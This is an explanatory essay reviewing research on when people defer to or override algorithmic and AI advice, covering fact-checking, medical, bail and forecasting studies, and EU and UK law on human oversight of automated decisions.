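When the AI's estimate was 50%, copying it would have been no better than flipping a coin, and participants got 62% of statements right. But when the estimate was below about 33% or above about 69%, they did worse than they would have by copying it. These differences nearly cancelled out, so participants got 73.5% of statements right overall, while the AI alone would have got 73.3%.

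The resulting rule lets the AI decide when its estimate is below 33% or above 69%, and otherwise lets a person decide after seeing the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues tested this rule against alternatives on new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI, for every statement | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |
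| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |

Both mixed arrangements beat the AI alone, so people did add something. But nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the rest made no detectable difference.

Participants' answers suggest that they underused the AI because they trusted themselves too much, rather than because they distrusted it. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how strongly participants responded to each source of evidence compared with someone who combined the two correctly.

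For example, suppose that half of all statements are true, the AI puts a statement at 80%, and a participant's own search points to 30%. As odds, these are 4 to 1 and 3 to 7. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct way to combine them is to multiply the odds:

4 × 3/7 ≈ 1.7, or a 63% chance that the statement is true

In a simple version of the model, participants behaved as if they raised the AI's odds to the power 0.8 and their own to the power 1.6, where the correct power for both is 1:

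4^0.8 × (3/7)^1.6 ≈ 0.78, or a 44% chance

The participant therefore answers "false" when the evidence as a whole favours "true". The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and it relies on assumptions about how people combine evidence, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

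People can reject an algorithm's good advice without having anything against algorithms. Someone who overrates their own evidence would probably neglect a colleague's advice too. In one of the admissions experiments, when Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for less precise predictions, which are easier to get right, participants became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model hadn't changed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) even found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm, though they gave too little weight to advice in general.

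The fact-checkers also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when its estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. This looks like the complacency that aviation researchers described, but the fact-checkers still rejected the AI's confident answers often enough to lower their own accuracy.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues used their 2024 data on people to project results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. Under the best division of labour, people would still decide about 14% of cases, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people decided every case after seeing the model's estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The projection assumes that people would respond to a given estimate from the new model exactly as they did to one from GPT-4o.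 It also concerns politically neutral statements with recorded answers, and accuracy was the only goal.

### Doctors and a familiar test

The fact-checkers were members of the public, and experts may have a different problem. In an earlier study, which Agarwal and colleagues cite for contrast, radiologists gave the AI's predictions far too little weight but did not overrate their own evidence.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found similar scepticism among 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. The doctors read descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection, judged how likely an infection was and chose a treatment. They then received a diagnostic result and answered again. Some doctors, chosen at random, saw the result presented as an AI prediction, while others saw it presented as an equally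 accurate dipstick test, which doctors commonly use for these infections.

Doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to a dipstick test. If a dipstick result would have raised a doctor's estimate from 50% to 70%, the same result from the AI would have raised it to only about 62%. Roughly a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI. They worked in clinics that used less technology in general, but they practised and prescribed much like the doctors who used the AI, so there is no sign that they were unusually good or bad doctors.

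The experiment shows that the label mattered, but the 41% alone doesn't show that doctors gave the AI too little weight, since they might have given the dipstick too much. A doctor who has used dipsticks for twenty years also knows when they tend to fail, and may reasonably be more cautious with a new tool of the same average accuracy.

Doctors who used the AI wrongly treated positive and negative results as equally informative. They also counted the same evidence twice when they saw the AI's prediction alongside another result that added no new information. In this experiment the AI led to more antibiotic prescriptions, even though many of the doctors were sceptical of it.

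### Judges who override risk scores

Bail hearings provide evidence from real decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large US city where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing a court date or committing a new offence before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge decides, and by law may consider only that risk. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that between October 2016 and March 2020 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

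These rates don't show that the judges were wrong. A judge may agree with the algorithm about who is risky but think the city should detain fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, they compare those 70 with the 70 who have the lowest risk scores. A judge who is merely more lenient than the algorithm's designers will release the same 70 people and see the same amount of misconduct, so any difference in misconduct must come from choosing different people.

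The judge will have detained some of the algorithm's 70, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved. The researchers could estimate this because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 14% and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of about 16% if everyone in the group went free, which is the rate the algorithm would have achieved. A judge with the same overall release rate and 18% misconduct has done two points worse than the algorithm.

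On average, misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers changed the method of extrapolation or counted only one type of misconduct.

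The weaker judges relied too much on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to vivid cases. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they detained more of the low-risk defendants they saw next, which did not detectably reduce misconduct.

Judges also seem to care who gets blamed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, although misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge can point to the recommendation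 if a released defendant commits a violent crime. So a judge may follow or reject the same algorithm for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

### When an override is right

The main objection to this evidence is that a person may have information the system lacks. If the funder's system ranks an application highly and a panel member knows that the lead scientist has just left the university, overriding the ranking is sensible. The admissions experiments largely excluded this possibility by giving participants the same data as the model. This makes them a clean test of whether people use a better forecaster, but unlike most professional work.

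People with private information don't necessarily use it well, however. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and to use the same weight whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 ice creams and 100 packs of batteries. The manager knows about a street festival that isn't in the algorithm's data, and correctly expects to sell 200 ice creams. The manager has no extra information about batteries but guesses 140, and the shop will actually sell 100. If the manager averages each guess with the algorithm's prediction, the forecasts are 150 ice creams, which is 50 too few, and 120 packs of batteries, which is 20 too many. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, which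 looks moderate, but the manager should have ignored the algorithm on ice cream (a weight of 0) and followed it on batteries (a weight of 1).

In an online experiment with 20 products, this habit of averaging increased prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which factors the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, because they could better judge when to depart from its prediction. In a third, training people to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for what they alone knew reduced error by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a reason that asking for an adjustment works better than asking for a fresh forecast. A person who makes a whole forecast has to process the public data again, which the algorithm has already done consistently, and adds random error in doing so.

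In the laboratory, researchers can give participants private information and check whether they override the algorithm when that information helps. In a courtroom, researchers have to infer whether judges do this. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted judges' release decisions using only the data available to both the judges and the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, which suggests that the other information they had about defendants helped. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, apparently because their attempts to use extra information just made their decisions less consistent. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

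Agarwal and colleagues separated what people know from how well they use it by combining the AI's estimates and participants' answers in a statistical model. The model got 75.3% of statements right, about two points more than either the AI alone or participants who could see its estimates. Participants' answers therefore contained useful information that the AI lacked, but participants lost the benefit by weighing the evidence badly, which caused at least 7.7% of their errors.

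These methods evaluate a person's overrides as a group, because a well-founded decision to release someone can still end badly. They also need a lot of data. The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement, so a court would have struggled to identify them without records of many cases. The research funder would have even more difficulty evaluating overrides, since it never learns what its rejected projects would have produced. To use the same method, it would have to randomly assign applications to panels with different approval rates and agree on what counts as a successful project.

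## The case that it depends on the task, the person and the kind of test

Very similar experiments can support opposite conclusions about deference. Greek teachers corrected a harsh mark less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, while Danish doctors changed their minds less in response to a test result with the same kind of label. Some researchers conclude that people have no general tendency to defer to algorithms or to resist them, and that the response depends on what the advice is about, who receives it and what the experimenters ask people to do with it.

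### The same advice under two labels

Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it is labelled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues, who coined the term, gave participants identical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. The researchers measured how much weight participants gave the advice.

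| Task | Participants | Weight with algorithm label | Weight with human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much a stranger would like a potential date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the first task, the person weighed 164 pounds and the advice was 163. Given the average weight participants placed on the advice, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would have moved to 174 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but only to 177 when it was labeled as human. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics to predict the results of the dating task, they wrongly expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

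People's preference for the algorithm shrank when the alternative was their own judgment. In a version of the airline task from the Dietvorst experiments, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. While 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, only 66% chose it over themselves. Their confidence in the algorithm was similar in both cases, but they had more confidence in themselves than in another participant.

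The findings of Logg and colleagues and those of Dietvorst and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also tended to prefer the model, or were indifferent, until they saw it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues gave no feedback on performance, so their results describe how people treat an algorithm before they know its record. People are often in that position, because a forecast about a war or a pension may take years to prove right or wrong.

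Expertise also mattered. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. When it was, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. That accuracy comparison covers only three events, though, and in one case the advice gave a 12% chance to something that happened.

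People can appreciate algorithms and still use them too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one random person's estimate and the algorithm's advice as drawing on estimates from 314 people. A participant should give one other person's estimate about as much weight as their own, but give nearly all the weight to an average of 314 estimates.

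| Adviser | Sensible weight | Actual weight | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other person | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Algorithm using 314 estimates | about 1 | 0.34 | about 0.66 |

Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but they also underused it by a larger margin. Both "people prefer algorithms" and "people ignore good algorithms" would be accurate headlines for this experiment.

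### Capable and impersonal

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans when they think both that the AI is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to somebody's individual circumstances. If either condition fails, they prefer humans.

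MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection and sorting large datasets as tasks that meet both conditions, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks where people resist AI. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says people resist because they see themselves as unique and doubt that an AI can understand their personal situation.

When both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. If people rated both on the same scale, the average rating for AI would be at about the 61st percentile of ratings for humans in the first case and the 31st in the second.

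Unsurprisingly, people prefer an adviser they consider more capable. The more informative claim is that capability alone is not enough to make people prefer AI. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* tests this by splitting the tasks at the median on each dimension. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI, and the last column gives the range in which about 80% of new results of the same kind should fall.

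| Perceived AI capability | Need for personal attention | Average preference | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

People preferred humans for personal tasks even when they thought highly of the AI. But every range includes zero, so even if we know that a task is impersonal and suits AI, we can't reliably predict whether people in the next study will prefer the AI or the human. The framework still did better than some obvious alternatives. When the researchers instead sorted tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, no combination significantly predicted a preference for AI.

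Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, when studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and when each participant judged either an AI or a human rather than both. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, and appreciation was stronger in countries with low unemployment. Lu suggests that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to embrace it. This is plausible, but countries differ in so many ways that these comparisons are weak evidence for any particular explanation.

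Participants in the dating task in Logg and colleagues' research were predicting a stranger's feelings and had no wish to be understood themselves, so the task may not be an exception even though romance is very personal. Many studies in the meta-analysis asked patients, customers or job applicants how they felt about AI, and these people often do want to be understood. A research funder's panel might therefore welcome an AI ranking that the applicants resent.

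The studies in the supplement date from 2000 to 2022, so they mostly tested people's reactions to systems much less capable than current language models. If people now think AI is more capable, the framework predicts more appreciation for impersonal tasks and continued aversion for personal tasks. The second prediction could fail, because a chatbot that asks about someone's circumstances may not seem impersonal.

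Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people's preferences depended on whether they had to act on the advice. Bystanders, who only evaluated it, showed no significant preference between AI and humans. Decision-makers, who had to accept or reject a recommendation, generally preferred human advice, although less so when the decision felt remote from their own lives. For example, people rated an AI's health plan as highly as a human's, but were more likely to adopt the plan if a human recommended it.

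Logg and colleagues' participants had to act on the advice and still favoured the algorithm. But they were guessing a stranger's weight for entry into a $10 raffle, a decision with very little bearing on their own lives. A study of how people rate AI-written advice is therefore weak evidence of whether they would follow it about their own health.

### Who receives the advice

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

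In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The advice was right in about half of these rounds, so it could mislead people only in the rest. In rounds with wrong advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task and knowledge of AI.

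Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. This conclusion is doubtful because they counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it, which seems to include people whose first answer was already correct.

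The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, so the advice was right in about 258. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of this correct advice. For all of these to be genuine, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds, although they got 77% right in practice. In most of the 229, the cadet probably agreed with the AI from the start. The result for wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because it counts only cadets who changed their answer.

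The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. For the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

Military education may explain this, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took part in 2025, three years after the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. High stakes may also matter. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes another military study that found strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack risked high collateral damage.

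Another experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether people use advice well. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction said to come from either an AI or humans, and exactly half the predictions were right. The label made no significant difference. On average, people agreed with the AI on 48.4 of the 80 faces and with the humans on 46.9.

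On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues interpret this as strategic use, in which people rely on guidance when it is useful and disregard it when it isn't. But in an earlier study, people without any guidance classified such faces correctly about 67% of the time. Someone who did equally well and never looked at the predictions would agree with about 27 of the right ones and 13 of the wrong ones:

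- **Right predictions:** 30.3 − 26.8 = 3.5 more agreements than expected without guidance
- **Wrong predictions:** 17.3 − 13.2 = 4.1 more agreements than expected without guidance

The predictions apparently led people to wrong answers about as much as to right ones, so accuracy stayed at about 66%. The comparison is approximate because the 67% comes from different participants, but it suggests that people could often recognise a real face but were poor at recognising a good prediction.

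People may also accept advice because it fits what they already believe. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. In the second experiment, however, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. It did not appear when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, so it isn't clear how common selective adherence is in government.

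*'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, found that they trusted and followed recommendations from a mock predictive policing system when these matched their professional intuition. Explanations made no difference to their trust. This tendency to follow intuition gives some protection against a bad system, because officers may reject recommendations that seem wrong. But it also means that a fair system will have the least influence where it could do the most good, on officers whose intuition is biased.

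An average rate of reliance can hide differences between groups. Suppose an official follows 80% of negative predictions about one ethnic group and 40% of equally accurate ones about another. If the groups are the same size, the official follows 60% overall, which looks like moderate reliance, but people in the first group are twice as likely to suffer the consequences.

### Deciding together and deciding repeatedly

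In most of these experiments, one person considered one recommendation. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies in which consumers chose between human and algorithmic recommenders. People were less averse to the algorithm when deciding with someone else, apparently because they wanted a neutral source. They were more likely to use it when they and their partner had different goals. A couple who disagree about a holiday might suspect a friend of taking sides but accept a suggestion from an algorithm.

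If this extends to committees, a physicist and a biologist on the funder's panel might both prefer the system's ranking to each other's. But an algorithm that seems neutral can still favour one side, for example because it learned from past grants that mostly went to physics. Also, the consumers were choosing a recommender, so their choices don't show how much weight a group gives to the recommendation.

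Reliance can also change as people get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility. They distinguish four effects. To illustrate these, suppose four groups of equally skilled reviewers reach their 200th eligibility check with different histories.

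| Reviewers' history | Correct on the 200th check |
|---|---|
| Never had advice | 70% |
| Get advice now for the first time | 80% |
| Had advice from the start | 74% |
| Had advice until now, when it is withdrawn | 66% |

The immediate effect of advice is 80 − 70 = 10 percentage points. The habituation effect, which comes from having had advice all along, is 74 − 80 = −6. Added together, they give the global effect of using the system throughout:

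global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 10 − 6 = 4

The skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4, so reviewers who lose the system do worse than those who never had it. A one-day trial would measure the 10-point gain but not the other three effects.

Many trials show or hide the advice at random for each case. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give a biased estimate, because a reviewer who has no advice on one case may still behave differently after seeing advice on the previous fifty. They propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have advice, some never do, and others start or stop having it at different times. Comparing these groups separates the four effects.

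Their paper shows how both sides of the dispute could be describing the same person at different times. A doctor might check a new system carefully, stop checking after months without a mistake, and then ignore its advice for weeks after one embarrassing error. The paper is about method, so it doesn't establish whether people usually become more or less reliant.

### Choosing an adviser and following its advice

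Separating what people prefer from what they do resolves some of the disagreement. Himmelstein (2022), in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, summarises three studies in which people received forecasting advice from human experts, an algorithm or a combination of the two. The source did not affect how much they changed their forecasts. They revised only about half the time, even though the advice would have improved their accuracy on average. But they said they preferred the combination. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, also found that people's preference for an adviser doesn't help predict what they do with the advice.

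The kind of test may explain why some findings contradict each other. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that in some research, people preferred algorithms until they received feedback on performance and preferred human judgement afterwards. Other research found the opposite. The first group of studies asked people to choose between forecasts, while the second measured how much people changed their own forecasts after advice.

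Self-reports of behaviour have similar problems. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on about 50 of the 80 faces, while those who said they had not used it agreed with it on about 44. The researchers suggest that some participants misremembered, but people can also consider the guidance every time and still disagree with it.

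The evidence is strong enough to reject both the claim that people generally defer to algorithms more than to humans and the claim that they generally trust algorithms less. Whether people favor the algorithm depends on the task and the alternative offered, and in several experiments, labeling advice as algorithmic or human makes no detectable difference. But with enough conditions to choose from, researchers can explain almost any result afterwards. Even the two best-supported conditions predict individual studies poorly, as the wide ranges in the meta-analysis show.

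Average reliance also doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. The reviewer in the 100-case example accepted 84 recommendations and made 76 correct decisions. Another reviewer could also accept 84 but make 96 correct decisions, by accepting all 80 right recommendations and only four wrong ones.

An experiment that could decide between the views would give the same professionals several kinds of task, some personal and some impersonal. The researchers would randomly vary whether the advice has an AI or a human label and whether it is right, and would use Wang and Baiocchi's staggered starts and stops to follow changes over time. They would also record first answers in some cases, to separate influence from independent agreement. The views make different predictions:

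- **General deference:** people accept wrong advice more often under the AI label in most tasks.
- **General resistance:** people reject right advice more often under the AI label in most tasks.
- **Dependence on the task:** the effect of the label changes direction between tasks, in a way that the researchers predicted in advance.

Testing the same people throughout would also show whether those who defer on one task tend to defer on others, as they would if deference were a personal trait.

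The experiment would be expensive if the AI were good, because each professional would need to work through hundreds of cases to show how they handle its mistakes. A system that is right 95% of the time makes only 20 errors in 400 cases. Researchers could add more errors, as many existing experiments do, but people who notice them will reasonably trust the system less.

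## The case for a human with the final say

Most experiments on deference test whether a person and a system get more answers right together than apart. But accuracy is only one reason to want a person to decide. A person can deal with cases the system wasn't designed for, and can answer to whoever the decision affects. Many people also feel that someone who may lose their income or home deserves to have a person consider their case.

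These reasons are often given together, but they require different things of the human, and only some of them depend on the system being worse than a person at the task. The system may well be better than a person. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, acknowledges in a speech on automated decisions that an algorithm can often find patterns that humans overlook, and so decide more accurately.

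### If the system is more accurate

Of the arguments for giving a human the final say, the one about catching errors weakens most as a system becomes more accurate, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch. EDPS adds that relying on reviewers can make the system worse, because an organisation that expects them to catch defects may test the system less thoroughly.

The argument about unusual cases is stronger. EDPS gives the example of a welfare claim where income records conflict with the claimant's declaration, or where the claimant's hardship is undocumented. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims, 50 of them unusual, and its system gets 98% of ordinary claims and 40% of unusual ones right. Officials get 90% of ordinary claims and 80% of unusual ones right.

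| Who decides | Ordinary claims right (of 950) | Unusual claims right (of 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 931 | 20 | 951 |
| Officials | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| The system for ordinary claims, officials for unusual ones | 931 | 40 | 971 |

The system outperforms the officials by 56 claims overall, but the best arrangement still leaves the unusual claims to officials. That arrangement works only if someone can tell which claims are unusual. EDPS warns that systems often can't assess their own limits, and may not hand a case to a human even when they detect high uncertainty. If this system handed over only half of the unusual claims, the total would fall to 961.

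If the system also became better at unusual claims, much of this reason would disappear, but not all of it. An official might excuse a recently bereaved claimant for missing a deadline. Records of past claims can't settle whether that is right, so it is unclear what "more accurate" would mean for that kind of decision.

People also need someone to answer to them, however accurate the system is. If it is right 99% of the time, an agency that handles half a million claims a year will still make 5,000 mistakes, and each affected claimant needs someone who can explain the decision, hear their side and change the outcome. An official can do this by reopening cases on request, without making every initial decision, provided they have the power to correct mistakes. Without that power, the official is mainly someone to blame. The EDPS compares this to aviation, where a verdict of "pilot error" often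 hides poor training or a badly designed cockpit.

Of the reasons to give a human the final say, respect for the person depends least on accuracy. Scoring treats a claimant as one of many people with similar data, whereas a human decision-maker can listen to what this claimant has to say and must take responsibility for refusing. On this view, even a correct refusal can wrong someone if nobody considered their case.

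One objection is that officials also treat people as data points. A clerk who reads an entitlement off a printed table pays the claimant little attention. Respect therefore requires more than a human's presence, and anyone who defends human decisions on this ground has to say what the human must do. They also have to consider accuracy. In the example above, having officials decide everything would mean 56 more wrong decisions, and some of those claimants would surely have preferred the right answer from a machine. A right to a hearing on request would preserve some of the respect with far fewer additional errors, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a person should make every such decision.

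### "Solely automated" decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, connects this right with human dignity, on the principle that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision.

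Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still offer safeguards. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, these include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

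The exception for consent makes little sense if the purpose of Article 22 is to catch errors, because agreeing to an automated decision doesn't make it more accurate. The exception makes more sense if the purpose is respect, since people who chose an automated decision have less reason to complain that nobody treated them as people. The safeguards mostly serve answerability, because they bring in a human after the decision, for those who ask.

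The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. A bank could have a clerk look at each credit score and press a button, then claim that the clerk decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which would not tell her how it had weighted the data behind her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

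The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get the score explained, since the lender couldn't explain it and the agency, which could, wouldn't have had to. The ruling therefore depends on who has real authority over the outcome, regardless of who formally signs the refusal. It is less clear how much influence counts as "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A score that a lender follows in two-thirds of cases would be harder to classify.

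Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for breaking Article 22 by making fully automated decisions about its drivers. Uber's software suspended accounts flagged for possible fraud and permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. Uber is appealing and says people are now involved in these decisions.

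### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers decision support. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a company that provides a "high-risk" AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

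Under the AI Act, overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they found no explanation in its legislative history. The Act therefore addresses excessive deference but doesn't mention algorithm aversion, although the fact-checkers and bail judges in earlier experiments lost accuracy by overriding good advice. An overseer who heeds the warning could reject more good recommendations.

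Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the provider is the wrong organisation to bear the duty, or at least should not bear it alone. The provider has to make awareness possible, but automation bias occurs in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and depends partly on conditions there. A provider can put a clear warning on the screen, but it cannot control how many cases an official must finish in a morning. Enforcement is also difficult, because proving that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

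According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to take effect for many of these systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation was published on 24 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

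According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on those dates only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefits agency that introduces one in 2027 could run it for about three years before Article 14 applies.

### Britain and California

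Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it in February 2026. Under the new rules, organisations may fully automate most significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

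Article 22C brings in a human only after the decision, which does little for people who don't complain. If an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and one in ten of those claimants asks for human intervention, at least 900 wrong refusals will stand.

The new rules replace the EU's vague "solely" with a more useful definition. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a clerk who only presses a button isn't enough. Under the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The text doesn't specify how much profiling is too much.

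British public bodies also have older duties that apply whether or not they use a computer. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains that whoever receives a legal power must normally exercise it themselves, so a court might treat a decision effectively made by a computer as unlawful delegation. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns against reducing a wide discretion to accepting or rejecting an algorithm's recommendation. For example, if an official can lawfully reduce, delay or waive a debt, the software shouldn't offer only "recover" and "don't recover".

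Public bodies must also take reasonable steps to find the information they need. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case about whether a minister had good enough grounds to intervene in a council's plans for its schools. The duty is a promising basis for challenging a rubber-stamped decision, because an official who never opened the file may not have had the necessary information.

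However, the duty is weaker than it sounds. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* explains that the public body decides how thoroughly to inquire, and that a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. An agency could argue that its system had already gathered everything relevant, and a court might well accept this for a routine claim.

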